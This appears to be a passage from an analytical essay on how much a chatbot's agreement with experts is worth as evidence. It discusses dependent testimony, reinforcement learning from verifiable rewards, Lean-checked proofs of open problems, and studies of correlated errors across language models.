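Pilditch and colleagues calculate how much a second report is worth when people sometimes make mistakes in passing on evidence. In their example, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and two friends, Alex and Jessie, each pass on a forecast with some chance of getting it wrong. (The published figures are consistent with each friend reporting the forecast correctly 80% of the time.) When Alex says there will be a storm, the listener's belief should rise to 68%. If Jessie then says so too, it should rise to 82% if she heard a separate forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one as Alex.

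So Jessie's report adds support even when it rests on the same evidence as Alex's. Alex might have misheard, and a second report makes it more likely that the forecast predicted a storm. With enough friends, the listener could be almost certain of what the forecast said, but her confidence in a storm would never pass 80%, because that is how often forecasts are right. If each friend had heard a separate forecast, enough reports could bring her confidence in a storm as close to 100% as she liked. Likewise, a chatbot that relies on the same clinical guideline as a doctor offers some protection against the doctor misremembering it, but none against a mistake in the guideline.

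### When dependence makes evidence stronger

Dependent agreement can be stronger evidence than independent agreement, as an example from Barnett shows. Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, but they are good at different kinds of problem and never get the same problem wrong. They agree on two-thirds of the problems and are always right when they do, so an onlooker who sees them agree can be certain of the answer. Agreement between two independent students with the same scores would make him only 96% confident. For the same reason, a chatbot that was strong exactly where doctors are weak would be a valuable second opinion, even if it was no more accurate than they are.

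Dependence can also help someone who doubts the source itself. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), as summarised by Pilditch and colleagues, compared repeated tests using one instrument with the same number of tests using several. Positive results from several instruments usually confirm a hypothesis more strongly. But repeated positives from one instrument also suggest that it isn't just producing noise, which can matter more if its reliability was in serious doubt.

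In a simplified version, an instrument either works perfectly or is broken and gives a positive result at random one time in five. Suppose the tester thinks each instrument is only 20% likely to work. Two positives from one instrument then multiply the odds on the hypothesis by about 7, while one positive from each of two instruments multiplies them by about 5. A broken instrument gives two positives in a row only one time in twenty-five, so the repeat is good evidence that the instrument works. If the tester had thought each instrument 80% likely to work, two instruments would give much more support than one, multiplying the odds by 441 rather than 101.

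A user who suspects that a chatbot is guessing about an obscure drug could likewise ask again in several new conversations. If the answers vary, it probably was guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than consistent readings from the instrument, because that calculation assumes that a broken instrument makes a new error each time. A model that has learned a popular mistake, like a gauge with a stuck needle, will give the same wrong answer every time.

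### Danny, who reports what others told him

The patient hears only the chatbot, not the people whose writing trained it. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the standard tools fail in this sort of case. In their example, Alex and Jessie both talk to a third friend, Danny, and the listener hears only from Danny, who says there will be a storm. Whether Alex and Jessie had heard the same forecast should still matter, but it is unclear how much.

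The standard tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow to each uncertain thing from whatever directly influences it. Each thing also has a table giving its probability for every combination of those influences. The user supplies the tables and the network calculates the other probabilities, including the 82% and the 76%. To add Danny, she has to supply a table for him. Pilditch and colleagues give him a 70% chance of saying "storm" if both friends said it, 30% if neither did and 50% if they split. Belief in a storm then comes out at about 57%, whether or not the friends shared a forecast. They conclude that the network can reflect the difference a shared forecast makes only if the user writes it into Danny's table herself, but she wanted the network to tell her how large that difference is.

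This seems to overstate the problem a little. The two cases come out equal because, in this table, each "storm" that Danny hears raises his chance of saying "storm" by the same 20 points. If he said "storm" only when both friends did, his report would reveal what both had said, and the listener's belief should be 82% or 76%, as before. She can therefore use a network to assess Danny's report if she knows how he turns two reports into one, but the network doesn't show how he does this or how he ought to. A sensible Danny would ask his friends whether they had heard the same forecast and would be more cautious if they had. If the listener fills in the table by assuming that Danny is sensible, however, the result may not apply to the real Danny.

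A language model faces Danny's problem, with millions of sources in place of his friends. A hundred web pages that recommend a treatment might report a hundred separate trials or repeat one press release. Companies remove many exact duplicates from their training data, but a paraphrase of a press release is hard to tell from a new report. If the model treats the pages as separate support, it has double counted before the user asks her question, and she can't tell this from the verdict. People also now publish text that chatbots helped to write, and companies train new models on it. This makes the influence circular, and an ordinary Bayesian network doesn't allow cycles.

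Pilditch and colleagues suggest passing on details along with conclusions as a partial remedy. Three neighbours who each say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm are obviously repeating one sighting, while three who say that someone saw a bear might be reporting three separate sightings. Similarly, a patient can ask a chatbot which studies its verdict rests on and find out whether her doctor had the same ones in mind. But the studies it names may not be what produced the verdict, so they are more useful as things to look up than as an account of where the verdict came from.

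Researchers can also put thousands of questions with known answers to a language model, which the listener cannot easily do with Danny, and count how often it agrees with experts who are right and with experts who are wrong. These counts give them the probabilities they need without knowing how the model combined its sources. But the counts are averages, so unless someone has sorted the questions first, they will mix questions on which a hundred pages reflect a hundred trials with questions on which a hundred pages reflect a single trial.

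## The view that an AI can have a source of its own

A model that learned only from text could check the experts' claims only against other things people had written. A model trained on verifiable rewards can also learn the right answer to a question from an automatic check, even if most of the people whose text it read got it wrong. On such questions, its agreement with the experts could be worth as much as a second laboratory's result, because it might well have disagreed if they had been wrong.

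### Learning from results instead of people

David Silver and Richard Sutton make this case most clearly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what succeeds. They expect AI systems to learn from their own interactions and observations, which Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes as moving "beyond learning solely from human data".

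They argue that a model that imitates people can learn only what people have written down, and that one trained on human ratings can learn only what raters approve of. If a rater judges an answer without trying it out, she will mark down a good idea that she fails to appreciate, and the model will learn to avoid it. A system that observes what happens when someone acts on the idea doesn't have this problem.

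In *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) says that the proposal builds on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker matters more than the number of proofs. A copier could produce as many, but the checker would have rejected any of AlphaProof's proofs that repeated a human mistake.

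### How a checker's marks change a model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on verifiable rewards usually works. The model writes several solutions to a problem, say eight. A program compares each final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives each solution a mark of 1 or 0. The mark doesn't depend on how well the solution reads.

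The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. A widely used method called GRPO calculates

advantage of an attempt = (its mark − the group's average mark) / the standard deviation of the group's marks

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. The procedure makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

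Suppose the six wrong attempts all contain a popular mistake that the model picked up from its training text. More training by imitation would strengthen the mistake, while training on the marks would weaken it. The model in an earlier example agreed with the experts on 95% of the questions they got right and 90% of those they got wrong, so its agreement was very weak evidence that they were right. If training on marks reduced the 90% to 30%, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, and the model's agreement would raise a user's confidence in the experts' answer from 80% to 93%.

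People still influence the result. The starting model learned from human text, which largely determines which solutions it tries. If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. People also choose the problems and write the tests and many of the stored answers. If experts shared a mistake and wrote it into an answer key, the program would give the right answer a 0 and train the model to repeat the mistake. A proof checker avoids this because it doesn't need an answer key.

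A program that checks only the final answer can also reward a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems their models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25, so luck explains few of these successes.

### Does the training add anything new?

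Yue and colleagues' better-known and more awkward finding uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. It shows what a model can do, even if only rarely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude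 that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that it also loses a few others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this by following individual problems instead of the total. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Limiting the training to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests. (Such problems are not hopeless: a model with a 1% chance of success fails eight times running 92% of the time.)

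Cai and colleagues got much the same result as Yue and colleagues from ordinary training, which changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points across five small models. Then, in each of three rounds, they had a teacher model supply worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of the smaller model's ability before the marking resumed. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The gain is good evidence that a model's range can grow, but poor evidence that a model can have a source of its own, because the new methods came from another model. If anything, the student's verdicts probably became easier to predict from the teacher's.

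Studies of the models' internals also report different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training but clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model wrote without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they measured different things.

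A middle position is that training teaches a model to combine skills it already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view, which simple arithmetic makes plausible. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a ten-step solution about 3% of the time. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will complete the solution about 60% of the time, although none of the steps is new. Whether models can learn completely new skills this way "remains unclear", according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

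This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone deciding how much weight to give a verdict, because she sees one answer rather than 256. Suppose a starting model gives a popular wrong answer in 60 attempts out of 100 and the right answer in one, and after training it gives the right answer in 80. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the starting model could already produce the solution. But nobody could have picked it out from the model's other answers without the checker, and people would have favoured the wrong one. So even training that adds no new ability can make a model's verdicts less dependent on what people think.

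The experiments used models that are small by commercial standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on the largest commercial models, because companies rarely release the starting versions.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on such problems. Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

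Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models each had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Four models solved nothing. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but these solutions don't count towards its score.

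These successes are few, but they are hard to explain as repetition, because no expert's answer was available for the model to repeat. The model may still have relied heavily on human work, perhaps for every technique it used. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only routine methods, and Bloom chose these 68 partly to avoid such problems.

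In all its other attempts in the official run, Astra ran out of budget without a verified proof, so its low score doesn't mean that it was usually wrong. The test therefore doesn't measure how good its opinion would be if someone simply asked whether a conjecture was true.

The test will also get harder to interpret, because future models may learn solutions from their training text. By the end of October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends.

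### When the proof carries the weight

Suppose a chatbot claims that a conjecture is true and supplies a formal proof that passes Lean's check. If the conjecture were false, the probability of a passing proof would be close to zero, whether the chatbot reasoned independently, copied an expert or typed at random. The likelihood ratio is therefore very large, and the user need not ask where the chatbot got the idea. She isn't really relying on its verdict any more, because the same proof would be just as good from a stranger.

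Adamczewski and Bloom list three things she still has to trust: the core of Lean, the program that compares the submission with the original statement, and the protected environment in which that program runs. Someone must also check that the Lean statement means what the mathematicians meant. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch AI had translated by machine.

OpenAI's recent announcements vary a good deal in how much of this support they have.

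| Results | What a computer has checked | What readers must still judge or take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems that Astra solved in Epoch AI's tests | All five proofs | Whether the Lean statements match the original questions |
| Ten results, August 2026 | All ten proofs | The same |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A Lean proof | The written paper, which differs from the Lean proof |
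| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About 42% of the main results | The other main results |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | Nothing that outsiders can see | The whole claim |

Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs for the August results have no gaps. The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The 42% figure comes from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says about a third of the results came with formal proofs. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The collection also includes claims about famous problems,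 including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported on them.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures have no bearing on whether a result with a Lean proof is true, but they would help a great deal in judging an unchecked result, especially if they showed how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false.

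Asking another chatbot about a result does not replace checking it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release and getting the reply that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". A reader then has two conflicting AI verdicts and no proof she can rely on.

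A proof that passes Lean's checks can establish less than people assume, as the Navier–Stokes result shows. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that one step in the written paper is a stronger statement than the corresponding step in Lean. The Lean version therefore can't guarantee the paper's argument, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) explains. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

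There is also a dispute over whose ideas the model used. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related equations, says that OpenAI's run began after word of his group's progress reached the company. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its programming tool, Codex. If the main ideas were Buckmaster's, the proof would be just as valid, but it would be much weaker evidence that an AI can reach such results without people.

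In late October OpenAI announced two results that show the difference between a proof others can check and a claim they have to take on trust. The first is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so the disproof is a *dissent*, a verdict that departs from the human consensus, and a model that only repeated the consensus would not have produced it. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could examine it. The second is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has withheld that proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, so for now everyone else has to trust the company and its model.

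### Questions without a checker

No program can check whether a war was avoidable, whether euthanasia is wrong or whether a tax reform will work. Silver and Sutton would reward a system for measured results in the world, which can sometimes work in medicine. A company could reward a model whenever a patient's rash cleared up after she followed its advice. But psoriasis can improve by itself, and the same steroid cream may relieve both psoriasis and eczema, so a recovery doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. The model also can't try eight treatments on the same patient and compare them, as it can with eight solutions to an equation. The effects of a tax reform take years to appear and are mixed with those of everything else that happened meanwhile, and historians can't rerun a war. On ethical questions, people disagree even about which result to measure.

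For such questions, companies fall back on human text, human ratings and expert-written answer keys. The model's agreement may then add something for the reasons in the previous section, but it is not confirmation from a separate source.

Skill gained on checkable problems may instead carry over to other subjects. A model that has learned to test its own steps in mathematics might also detect inconsistent dates in a historian's account. OpenAI encouraged this idea in July 2025, when it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and described it as a general reasoning system with no special training for that contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the same training system helped produce a model that came second in a programming contest. The critic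 Gary Marcus asked how far the results would transfer to other sciences. The programming result doesn't settle that question, because a computer can score programming contests too.

Huan and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than twenty models that had become better at mathematics and found that most carried little of the gain into other fields. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical training data, gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than gains from imitating worked solutions. But their tests still relied on questions with accepted answers.

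On questions that have no checker, the accepted answer is usually what experts think. If mathematical training raised a model's score on such questions, the model might have become better at finding the truth or only better at predicting experts. In the second case, its agreement with them would be worth less than before. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test that separates the two. Researchers could try one with questions on which most experts turned out to be wrong, such as historical disputes that newly opened archives later settled. They would need models whose training text ends before the archives opened, and could compare each model's answers before and after training on checkable problems. If the training made a model usefully independent, the model should agree less often with the experts who were wrong, without also agreeing less often with those who were right.

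## How often different models make the same mistakes

The patient who describes her rash to two chatbots needs to know how often the second would repeat a mistake by the first. She can't tell from how often chatbots agree, because good models often agree by both being right. Researchers have therefore focused on the questions that models get wrong. Models from different companies share many more mistakes than you would expect from their accuracy, but researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

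### Measuring shared error

Suppose two models each answer 90% of the questions in a test correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will get the same mark on 82%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this expected agreement when they compared image-recognition programs with people. Their measure, *error consistency*, takes Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing human raters, and applies it to the marks of two test-takers:

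κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 0.82 for the two models above. If they agree on 91% of the questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of zero means that they fail together exactly as often as their accuracy predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. A negative κ, which the patient would like from a second opinion, means that they tend to fail on different questions.

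Other researchers use the ordinary correlation coefficient, r. They score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the two models' scores. For two equally accurate models, r equals κ. With forecasts or numerical estimates, researchers can correlate the sizes of the errors instead.

Neither κ nor r takes account of which wrong answer each model gave. If one chatbot mistakes psoriasis for eczema and another mistakes it for ringworm, they have failed together, but their disagreement would at least warn the patient. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The patient needs both kinds of measure, because

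P(second repeats first's mistake) = P(second is wrong | first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both are wrong)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and have a κ of 0.5 for whether their answers are correct, the second is wrong in 55% of the cases where the first is wrong. If they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the second repeats 33% of the first's mistakes. It also agrees with 95% of the first's correct answers, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.33, or about 2.9. If the models were independent and chose at random among three wrong options when they erred, the ratio would be 27.

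### Shared wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

The 60% in that example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a public ranking of models at Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The paper also compared 349 models on 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, from a ranking by the AI company Hugging Face. There, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. On both rankings, nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance would predict.

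Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Llama model from Meta and a version of it that can also handle images did so 97% of the time, which is no surprise. But Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Choosing chatbots from different companies seems to help a patient avoid shared mistakes only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company matched on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, with another 8 for models built on the same basic design. Accuracy made a larger difference than company on Helm. The researchers estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate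 than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points.

Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that better models are converging on the same errors. Another possible reason is that answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and good models answer those questions correctly. Two accurate models will then seem to share a wrong answer when both are right. Such questions make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong 30% of the time, but nearly a third for a model marked wrong 10% of the time. Mistakes in the key can't explain all the overlap, since weak models share errors too, but they could make the best models' errors look more alike than they are.

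Shared errors also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers, and each model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Similarly, if a patient asks a second chatbot to check the first one's diagnosis, the second may accept a wrong diagnosis because it would have made the same mistake.

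In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to one randomly chosen model. Even with 20 employers, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably bad candidates, so the gap isn't entirely due to error. The newest models in this test date from late 2024, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for current ones.

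### Three models on 568 forecasts

A forecast can be too high or too low by any amount, whereas a multiple-choice test allows only a few wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from 2019 to 2025 from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from the 2024 generation of models, for the probability of each event. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the errors of the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites earlier research reporting correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

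Some of the outcomes may have appeared in the models' training text, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The mean correlation hardly changed (0.78). All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how much the models depend on each other, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two forecasters each toss a coin on every question to decide whether to answer 40% or 60%, and half the events happen, their errors will correlate at 0.96 even though they share no source. Both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Testing whether the models are conditionally independent would require correlating their errors separately for events that happened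 and events that didn't, which Spiro doesn't do. The claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is also weakly supported, because the human figure comes from other research rather than from the same 568 questions.

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasts. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from just before the launch with those from early 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers (r = 0.20), but they had also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

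That is weak evidence that people avoid the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since their mean squared error was about half that of the best model (0.084 against 0.161). In early 2023, none of the three models existed yet, so forecasters couldn't have consulted them.

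Spiro's last comparison suggests that the influence may have run the other way. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of events by 25 points on average, and the models overestimated by the same amount on technology questions. Across five subjects, the human and AI errors correlated at 0.87, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five subjects are too few to establish this. The correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after the launch, and the change could easily be chance.

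### The effective number of votes

Error correlation limits how much a panel of models can gain from extra members. Suppose n models estimate some quantity. Each model's errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from their mean), and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The error of the panel's average estimate then has variance

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent models that would do as well:

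**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

The panel is equivalent to n independent models when r is 0 and to a single model when r is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, however many models are added. The decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this limit in 1985 in a study of how much a decision-maker gains from consulting dependent sources.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the errors of two models correlated at 0.391 on average, so the panel was worth

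9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.2 votes

At that correlation, even a panel of thousands could not be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

| Average error correlation | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 (within the range Spiro cites for people) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 (Kohli's nine models) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
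| 0.77 (Spiro's three models) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

(Spiro says that the three forecasting models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. That is the ceiling for any number of models, and the formula gives 1.2 for three.)

The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for votes, but it fits the results when Kohli's nine models were unanimous. They all gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases. Two independent models with the panel's average accuracy of 67.5% would be wrong in about 10% of the cases where they agreed, if their errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels. Agreement among all nine models was therefore roughly as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

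Kohli tried several ways to make the models' errors less alike. Rewording the question, changing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's effective size fell to 1.9 independent votes. Using models from different developers hardly helped either. The error correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same developer than for pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers.

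Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because the models may use "contradiction" more loosely than the annotators did. On the sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling a pair a contradiction when most annotators didn't. This can't be the whole explanation, since Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 votes, on a test where the models chose the better of two replies.

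Kohli also estimates that panels of ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people because the majority of the annotators decides what counts as correct. Most of the annotators can therefore never be wrong about the same sentence pair, whereas all nine models can.

### Do the questions explain the overlap?

Two models may give the same wrong answer because the answer is tempting or the question is hard, so a shared mistake does not by itself show that they learned from the same text. For example, many people think the Sahara is the world's largest desert, although Antarctica is larger. Two people could easily both make this mistake without ever having read the same book.

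Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the two rankings that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, then measured the remaining agreement. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

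Taken alone, this would suggest that the models fail together mainly because some questions are hard. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question will also be classified as hard if every model has learned the same mistake from the same website. To show the effect of this, they analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, although those models surely have much in common. As they added models from other companies, which sometimes succeeded where OpenAI's failed, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method fails to detect their similarity.

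The patient can partly ignore this dispute. A second chatbot's agreement is worth less to her if it fails on the same hard questions as the first, whatever makes them hard, just as Chad's agreement with Beth was worth less when they shared a teacher. The cause matters more when she decides whom to ask next. A dermatologist who examines her skin may well avoid a mistake that both chatbots learned from the same websites, but may also get the rash wrong if it is simply hard to identify.

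Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected directly for the pull of tempting answers. They gave 38 models, some of them from 2026, questions from ten tests, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. They compared this with the rate they would expect from independent models:

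expected rate = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The last factor, h, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimated it from the other 36 models and averaged it over the questions. If most models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, h is high, and a match between this pair's wrong answers counts for less.

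They then put the excess on the same scale as κ, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5. The expected rate of shared wrong answers is 12.5%. If the actual rate is 25%, κ is 0.125/0.875, or 0.14, which is close to what Tieman and Markou found. When they grouped the pairs by how differently the two models wrote, the average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Tempting answers therefore explain some of the overlap but apparently not all of it.

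The correction could be too weak because it uses each model's overall error rate, which does not account for hard questions that make both models fail at once. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure does not separate failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer. The correction could also be too strong. If all 38 models learned the same mistake from the same text, it treats that mistake as an effect of the question itself and removes it.

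The difference between the bands is better evidence that the models themselves matter, because every pair faced the same tests. Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models' writing was by compressing their replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Replies that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also removed the part of the measure that depends only on which characters the models use. The pairs with the least similar writing showed about half as much excess overlap as the most similar pairs, and the link was weaker but remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Similarity in the meaning of two models' replies didn't help predict shared mistakes, so a user can't tell whether two chatbots are independent by whether they express different ideas.

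The format of a test can also create overlap. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. But this pattern depended on one small model, and without it a smaller excess overlap remained.

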